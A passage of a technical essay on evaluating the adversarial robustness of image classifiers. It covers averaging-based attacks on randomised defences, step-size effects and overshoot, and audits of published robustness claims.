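4. The attacker averages the n gradients, takes a sign step of size α and projects the result into the box.
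5. The next step uses n new draws.

An attack that draws ten patterns per step computes 10,000 gradients over 1,000 steps, fewer than a single exact average over all the patterns would need. Drawing new patterns at each step also makes the perturbation less likely to fit only a few of them.

Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, involve rounding, so they have no useful gradient. The attacker can apply the real transformation when computing the loss and treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a more general form of this approach, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

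### Resizing and padding under the stronger attack

The same paper used EOT to attack Inception v3 with random resizing and padding. The budget was 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each of 1,000 images had a random wrong class as its target, and an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. The attack reached the target class on every image, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

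The paper compares this with 32.8%, the lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had found for the defended Inception v3, and attributes the difference to overfitting to the 21 fixed patterns. That explanation fits the Carlini–Wagner attack, which left accuracy at 0.6% on the fixed patterns and 62.9% on random ones. But the 32.8% comes from FGSM with a budget of 10, which left accuracy at 30.4% even on the 21 patterns it was computed for, so FGSM failed mainly because one step was not enough.

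The fall from 32.8% to 0.0% therefore combines several changes. The new attack took many steps instead of one, used new draws at each step, and needed a smaller budget. The result shows that the defence doesn't work against an informed attacker, but not how much of the improvement came from averaging. The paper reports a result for this defence at only one budget, so it cannot show whether the attack's success ever fell as the budget grew.

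*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports similar results for other randomised defences. One set of ImageNet defences included random cropping and a method that rebuilds each image from patches of clean ones. Their designers thought it particularly important that attackers could not see the random choices, and had reported more than 60% accuracy for the strongest defence. EOT, combined with BPDA where necessary, reduced this accuracy to zero.

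Another defence randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it only against an attack with a single step and a single random draw. When attackers took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attackers also had to fix a numerical fault that made gradients explode, so averaging again accounted for only part of the attack's improvement.

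Random resizing and padding did much better against attackers who did not know about it. Xie and colleagues combined it with the adversarially trained network and entered it in a 2017 competition against 156 attacks. The combination came second of 107 defences with a score of 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. In their account of the competition, Kurakin and colleagues say that defences which process the image first can work in practice when the attacker doesn't know the model, but have failed when the attacker knows about them.

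### The same reversal in image segmentation

Arnab and colleagues tested four random changes to the input of a segmentation network: JPEG compression, blurring, changes in colour, and conversion to greyscale with random weights for the three colour channels. All four made the network substantially more robust to an iterative attack when the attacker ignored them. When the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and the other two gave no protection.

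An attacker who averages over a different kind of randomness from the one the network uses can lose much of this advantage. Perturbations computed for compression or blurring worked poorly when the network used greyscale conversion or colour changes instead. Perturbations computed for greyscale conversion carried over best to the other changes.

Arnab and colleagues plotted results for budgets from 0.25 to 32, with and without randomisation. This is the comparison needed to study overshoot, but they followed Kurakin and colleagues' rule for the basic iterative method, which fixes the step size α at 1 and uses more steps for larger budgets. At a budget of 32, the attack took 36 steps, each 3% of the budget. At budgets below 1, it took a single step, which projection shortened to the budget. The steps were therefore long relative to the budget only when the budget was tiny, so the attack could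 not overshoot at large budgets in the way FGSM does.

### A defence built from many transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a later defence than random resizing and padding, applies many more transformations in random order, including noise, blurring, colour changes, compression and cropping. Sitawarin and colleagues, who rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette because the original code was not available, say its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences.

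Much of BaRT's apparent strength came from testing it with an attack that used inaccurate gradients. Its designers had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient in their attack. Sitawarin and colleagues compared several gradients in a 40-step EOT attack with ε = 16/255 and α = 4/255. Accuracy was 52.32% with the imitation networks, 36.49% when the attack treated every transformation as if it changed nothing, and 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. The imitation networks could not reproduce cropping, for example, because each of their output pixels depended only on nearby input pixels.

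They then built a stronger defence of the same kind, with only differentiable transformations and automatically tuned settings. It averages the predicted probabilities over 20 draws.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Their attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, the standard EOT attack, which averages gradients over random draws, missed adversarial versions of at least 64% of the images. Averaging is therefore not enough to make an attack strong when the gradients are very noisy.

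### Gradient variance and the number of draws

Sitawarin and colleagues found that stronger attacks had gradients that varied less from draw to draw. They measured the variance of the gradient signs, which is 0 if all draws agree and 1 if the signs are completely random. The variance was 0.97 for standard EOT, so two independent draws gave the same sign in only about 51.5% of coordinates.

At this level of noise, at least 41% of the signs in a single draw differ from the more common sign for their coordinate. In the quadratic example, sign errors in 5% to 33% of coordinates corrected a step that was too long. An error rate of 41% or more would instead leave the step too short.

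Even a small reduction in variance made the attack more effective. When the attacker used the same order of transformations for all the draws within a step, the variance fell to 0.94 and two draws agreed in about 53% of coordinates. Accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44%, although fixing the order biases the gradient.

The benefit of more draws depended on what the attacker averaged. The next table gives accuracy on Imagenette for four objectives. The linear loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The attack in the last row also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, a technique designed to improve transfer attacks.

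| Objective | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws | 50 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy (standard EOT) | 74.81% | 74.46% | 76.06% | 82.34% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy of the average probability | 73.82% | 70.71% | 68.51% | 82.37% | 65.06% |
| Linear loss of the average scores | 70.67% | 66.59% | 62.48% | 80.67% | 58.26% |
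| Linear loss with skip connections | 66.93% | 62.57% | 59.61% | 80.10% | 51.68% |

More draws did not help standard EOT. Classifier accuracy under this attack was slightly higher with 20 draws than with 5, but two measurements of the same setting differed by up to 1.2 points, so the small rise is weak evidence of a real difference. A few draws with very high losses may dominate the average cross-entropy however many draws there are. For the other objectives, each doubling of the draws lowered accuracy by 2 to 4.4 points.

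Adding steps strengthened the attack at least as much as adding draws. With the linear loss, quadrupling the draws lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and increasing the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by 8.3. With the skip-connection technique, the extra draws lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and the extra steps by about 11. The attack was still improving after 800 steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues say that it needs more than a thousand before accuracy begins to level off.

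### The choice of update

Momentum improved the attack most. Sitawarin and colleagues used AggMo, which keeps several running totals of past gradient signs, each with a different decay rate, and moves the image by their average. Adding AggMo to standard EOT lowered the classifier's accuracy to 23%, while the better loss and the skip-connection technique without momentum lowered it to only 51%. All three together lowered it to 6.34%.

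Momentum averages gradients across steps. Suppose each new total is the sign of the current gradient plus 0.9 times the old total. Signs that always agree build up to 10, while independent random signs build up to a typical size of 2.3. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as averaging 19 draws at every step would.

With momentum, the image also moves up to ten times as far in one step when the signs agree, because the update uses the totals themselves and not just their signs. Momentum therefore changes the effective step size as well as the noise. Separating the two effects would require varying α for the attack with and without momentum. The reported comparisons vary the objective, the number of draws, the number of steps and the update, all at one budget for each dataset, so they do not show whether randomisation changes the best step size.

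Step size may also help explain AutoAttack's failure, because noise can make one of its components, Auto-PGD, shorten its steps too early. In a version meant for randomised classifiers, with 20 draws per step, Auto-PGD left accuracy on Imagenette at 85.62% even when one wrong answer at any point counted as a success. Sitawarin and colleagues give another reason for AutoAttack's weakness: it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes an error. On a randomised classifier, that error may be due to one lucky draw, and with more steps the attack could have found a perturbation that works on most draws. Their results do not separate the effect of this early stopping from that of shorter steps.

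Adversarial training with their own attack, using 50 steps of ε/8, raised the defence's accuracy under attack from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette. They think 50 steps were too few to produce useful training examples. The CIFAR-10 figure was still below the 45.30% they measured for ordinary adversarial training without randomisation.

### Momentum with averaging on CIFAR-10

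Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined EOT with the simpler momentum attack from Dong and colleagues. Each step averages the gradient over ten draws and adds it to half of the running total. They tested the attack on BaRT with the original transformations, including those with no useful gradient, and on Trash is Treasure, a defence that attacks the incoming image on one network and passes the result to a second network for classification.

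| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 1 transformation | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 92.5% | 43.5% |
| Trash is Treasure, transformer and convolutional network | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Trash is Treasure, two convolutional networks | 76.6% | 26.2% |

They report that this attack was stronger than both Auto-PGD and the momentum attack without averaging. The second comparison isolates the effect of averaging fairly well, because both momentum attacks used the same budget, step size, number of steps and amount of momentum. However, the averaged attack computed ten times as many gradients, and the attack without averaging could have used the extra gradients to take more steps.

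BaRT seems to get much more robust as it applies more transformations, but some of this increase probably comes from weaknesses in the attack. The attack took only ten steps, far fewer than Sitawarin and colleagues needed against a similar defence. With a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.0031, a coordinate reaches its limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and a single reversal leaves it at 80% of the budget or less. (This assumes that each step uses the sign of the running total. The printed formula omits the sign, although the multi-model version of the attack includes it.) More transformations make reversals more likely, so 43.5% may be well above the true robust accuracy. Rathbun and colleagues tested only one step size and one budget, so we cannot tell from their results whether longer steps would have helped.

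### Noise in the classifier's output

A defender can also randomise the output. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to the class probabilities that the classifier returns. They designed this defence for attackers who cannot compute gradients and can only submit images and read the answers. Such an attacker can estimate the slope of the loss for one pixel by measuring the loss with the pixel raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h, then dividing the difference by 2h.

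The noise makes these estimates very inaccurate. If it gives each measured loss a random error with standard deviation s, the error in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of s/(√2 · h). This is about 707 when s = 0.1 and h = 0.0001, the value of h that Park and colleagues normally used. On ImageNet, noise with a variance of 0.01 reduced the success rate of one such attack from 100% to 2%.

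The defence was much weaker against an attacker who had access to the network's gradients and could overcome it by averaging over a few samples. Averaging also helped attackers who could see only the network's answers, but in one attack it worked with one method of updating the image and failed with another.

Park and colleagues also varied h, which they call the step size. It is the distance between the points where the attacker measures the loss, while α determines how far the image then moves. A larger h slightly raised the attack's success rate on the randomised classifier and greatly reduced it on the ordinary one. This resembles overshoot, in which a long step fails without noise, but it comes from varying h, not α.

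A larger h reduces the error that noise causes in the slope. If h is ten times as large, the error in the example falls from 707 to 71, which is still large and may explain why the benefit was slight. An ordinary classifier has no such noise, and a large h can give the wrong slope. In the example of a loss whose slope changes from 0.3 to −0.3 at t = 5, the true slope at t = 4 is 0.3, but measurements at t = 2 and t = 6 give 0.15. An attack on an ordinary classifier can therefore fail because its gradient is inaccurate, even if no step passes a peak.

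## Audits of published robustness claims

The designers of a defence usually choose the attack, the budget and the step size for their own tests. When other researchers repeated these tests with stronger attacks, accuracy nearly always fell. Some of the repeat tests also indicate whether the original step size had inflated the reported accuracy.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, and the third is a version of Croce and Hein's boundary attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

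Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 networks. The median fall was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the designers had obtained using an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The largest fall, from 64.25% to zero, was for a network that Croce and Hein had retrained with the designers' code, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

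They did not rerun the original attacks, but their step-size tests on 43 of the networks, including all 13 with large falls, help to explain the results. Croce and Hein ran these tests with two other losses as well as cross-entropy. One was a margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. They designed the other, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

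Here z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 10, 8 and 2, with the first class correct, give −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying the scores by a thousand gives the same value, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero.

The table covers seven of the 13 networks.

| Defence | Published | Cross-entropy, ε/10 | Cross-entropy, ε/4 | Cross-entropy, 2ε | Margin loss, ε/4 | AutoAttack |
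|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 14.75% | 0.28% |
| Ensemble of three networks, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 6.09% | 1.02% |
| New training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| New training loss with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 56.02% | 56.04% | 56.22% | 44.41% | 43.48% |
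| Kernel mapping, MNIST | 64.25% | 20.61% | 20.27% | 20.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 55.30% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 36.32% | 36.03% | 34.19% | 35.53% | 18.50% |

### Which falls come from the step size

Step size had the clearest effect on the network with a restricted hidden space, where the longest steps lowered accuracy from 17.04% to 4.39%. The other two losses gave almost the same pattern. Short steps had therefore made this network look more robust than it was, which is the opposite of overshoot, where the steps are too long.

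Three of the 13 networks showed signs of overshoot. On two versions of the three-network ensemble and on one other CIFAR-10 network, steps of 2ε left more images correctly classified than steps of ε/4. But even the longest steps left accuracy well below the published figures. On the ensemble in the table, for example, accuracy was 17.23%, compared with the published 34.0%. The original attacks were probably weak for other reasons, such as too few steps or restarts.

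The change in the attack's loss function explains the drop in accuracy for the two networks trained with a new loss. It lowered accuracy by about 12 points on one and 85 on the other, while changing the step size made almost no difference. The attack's loss function also accounts for the last 20 points of the drop on the kernel-mapping network. However, ordinary PGD had already reduced that network's accuracy from 64.25% to about 20%, so the original test had some other weakness too.

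On feature scattering and four similar networks, both the loss and the step size mattered. With cross-entropy, steps of 2ε gave accuracies 6 to 9 points lower than steps of ε/4. AutoAttack brought accuracy 8 to 14 points below the lowest that PGD reached with any combination of the three losses and three step sizes. More than half of that drop came from aiming Auto-PGD at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

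The k-winners-take-all network is discontinuous, so its gradients are unreliable at any step size. Square Attack alone lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, and a longer run with ten restarts lowered it to 8.0% on 500 images.

Croce and Hein also retested nine results for randomised classifiers. All nine accuracies fell, seven by more than 10 points. Six of the nine came from one family of networks in which randomness had little influence, so Croce and Hein attacked the deterministic version and reused the resulting images on the others. Only the remaining three results were a test of averaging over random draws, and the largest fall among them was from 52.8% to 26.3%.

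### The logit-pairing case

Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores, or logits, to an image and its attacked version. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested it on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and a random wrong class as the target. They measured an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with the published 27.9%, and their attack reached the target class on 98.6% of the images.

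The designers' code used 20 PGD steps, and raising the number to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. They do not give its step size, and the designers told them that the published figure came from different, unreleased networks. The comparison therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but it does not establish exactly what was wrong with the original test.

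Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) describe their settings more fully in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also tested two methods that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which compares the scores of different clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. They trained their own networks for these two methods because no trained ones were available.

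On MNIST, the budget was 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 from one start, and the stronger attack took 200 steps of 50 from either one start or 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the budget was 16. The default attack took ten steps of 2, and the stronger attack took 400 steps of 4 from either one start or 100 starts.

| Network | Images | Default attack | Stronger attack, one start | Stronger attack, many starts |
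|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, designers' network | Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

The default step on MNIST was a thirtieth of the budget, and the stronger attack's step was about two thirds of it. The original attack therefore failed because its steps were too short and too few, not because they overshot. Its forty steps of 2.55 add up to 102, farther than a fully black or white pixel can move within the budget, so distance was probably not the main problem. Mosbach and colleagues found many small peaks in the loss, where an attack with short steps can get stuck.

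Their table changes the step size and the number of steps together, so the two effects can't be separated. It does isolate the effect of restarts, which lowered accuracy under logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0% but required up to two million gradients per image. For some images, only a few starting points led to a high enough loss.

At least one form of logit pairing held up under the strongest attack. A model trained with adversarial logit pairing on clean MNIST images kept an accuracy of 88.9%, about the same as with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness or the result of a distorted loss.

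### Warning signs and their limits

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or random. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper lists signs of this problem, and Carlini and colleagues include similar tests in their checklist.

Each sign can prove that an attack missed adversarial examples, but not that the defence is weak, because a stronger attack may find only a few more. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their tests are "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass them all and some of the strongest defences fail some.

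If a single-step attack such as FGSM breaks an image that an iterative attack such as PGD does not break at the same budget, PGD has missed an adversarial version of that image. It may be stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, or its steps may be too short or too long. A better result from PGD is only weak evidence that PGD is strong, because it can beat a very poor FGSM attack and still miss many examples. With a randomised classifier, FGSM may also win because the iterative attack overfitted to one random draw, as happened with random resizing and padding. The attacker should then average over draws before looking for other faults.

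If an attack's success rate falls when the perturbation budget is raised, the attack missed adversarial examples at the larger budget, since the larger box contains the smaller one. The cause may be overshoot or a misleading gradient, and the fall alone doesn't show which. With a randomised classifier, a small fall may be due to chance. Suppose the classifier is wrong on half of its draws for each of 1,000 attacked images. With one draw per image, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the difference between two budgets has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance.

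**The attack fails on some inputs even with an unlimited budget.** An attacker with no limit can replace any image with one from another class, so a sound search should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot of success against budget until it reaches 100%. Failure to reach 100% proves that the attack is flawed at very large budgets, but it may still work well at the small budget for which robustness is claimed. FGSM in particular can overshoot at a huge budget and not at a small one. With a randomised classifier, success averaged over draws should still approach 100%, provided that the classifier reliably gives the substitute image another label.

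**An attack without gradients beats one with gradients.** This sign appeared in Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST results. A gradient-free attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing to 54.1%, while default PGD reduced it only to 70.6%. PGD with more and larger steps reduced it to 39.0%, so the sign disappeared even though the true accuracy was at most 5.0%. The sign also appeared on the adversarially trained network, where accuracy was 92.9% under the gradient-free attack and 95.2% under default PGD, yet that network kept an accuracy of 88.0% under the strongest attack.

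If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack, that is a sign that the white-box attack is weak. This sign is much less useful for randomised classifiers, because gradient-free attacks do poorly on them. On one that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left accuracy at 78.61% and Auto-PGD left it at 48.81%. On such classifiers, a white-box attack will usually lower accuracy more than a gradient-free one even when it is far from the best possible attack.

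Random noise finds errors that a gradient attack misses, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. This works for a deterministic classifier, but a randomised one makes occasional errors even without added noise. If it misclassifies an image on 0.1% of draws, 10,000 tries will almost certainly produce an error even if the noise has no effect. The tester therefore has to retest the same noise on new draws before counting it as a success.

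### Correcting a sweep that rises and falls

Suppose FGSM leaves a deterministic classifier with accuracies of 60%, 35%, 50% and 70% at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Because each budget's box contains the boxes for all smaller budgets, the true robust accuracy at 8 and 16 is at most 35%. Reporting 70% at a budget of 16 would overstate robust accuracy by at least a factor of two.

Results for individual images can lower the bound further. FGSM breaks 40 of 100 images at a budget of 2 and 65 at a budget of 4. If five of the 40 survive at 4, the two attacks together break 70 images, leaving an accuracy of 30%. If the attack at 8 then breaks six images that no smaller budget broke, and the attack at 16 breaks three more, the accuracy falls to 21%.

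| Budget (ε) | FGSM accuracy | Lowest accuracy so far | Images not broken at any budget so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 8 | 50% | 35% | 24% |
| 16 | 70% | 35% | 21% |

The last column gives the bound to report. It follows Carlini and colleagues' advice to choose the most successful attack for each image before averaging, rather than the attack with the best average. But its values can't rise even if the attack is flawed, so the uncorrected curve should appear beside it. The corrected figures are also still upper bounds from FGSM, and PGD might lower them much further.

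Counting an image as broken if the classifier gets it wrong in any of several tests is misleading when the classifier is randomised. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of draws whatever the attacker does. Over four tests, this count would raise the apparent success rate from 10% to 34%. The tester should instead save the attacked images from each budget, use one set of draws to choose the most effective one for each original, and measure accuracy on new draws. Croce and Hein did something similar when they combined attacks on randomised classifiers. For each original, they kept the attacked image that the classifier got wrong most often in five runs, then measured accuracy on the chosen images.

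### Current evaluation practice

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. AutoAttack normally runs all four of its attacks on deterministic classifiers. For randomised classifiers, it has a separate version called "rand", which runs Auto-PGD with two losses and by default averages 20 gradients at each step.

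Auto-PGD sets its own step size, but anyone who also runs ordinary PGD has to choose one. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several step sizes, checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the attack's success rate, and reporting every setting. For randomised defences, they also ask researchers to state what the attacker knows about the randomness.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the researchers instead read the papers and code of thirteen defences for possible weaknesses, then built attacks to exploit them. They caution that a poor evaluation does not prove that the underlying technique has no merit.

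The "rand" version also leaves out the boundary attack and Square Attack. Croce and Hein had good reason to drop the boundary attack, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo it. But without Square Attack as well, the test relies entirely on Auto-PGD, which did poorly against Sitawarin and colleagues' randomised defence.

Habibi and colleagues' own results are an example of the problem. Their network contains artificial oscillators that start in random states. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they report 76.63% accuracy under the "rand" version, compared with 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence they compared. Square Attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, and they take this as the ordering to expect when gradients are informative. But Square Attack often fails on randomised classifiers anyway, so the ordering is weak evidence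 that the gradients are informative here.

Habibi and colleagues also note that accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, from 79.80% after 10 to 76.10% after 100, which they consider consistent with informative gradients. But a transfer attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%, so the white-box attacks had missed adversarial versions of many images. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. The transfer result is already below the earlier defence's 71.29%, but they did not run the same transfer attack on that defence, so it is unclear which is more robust.
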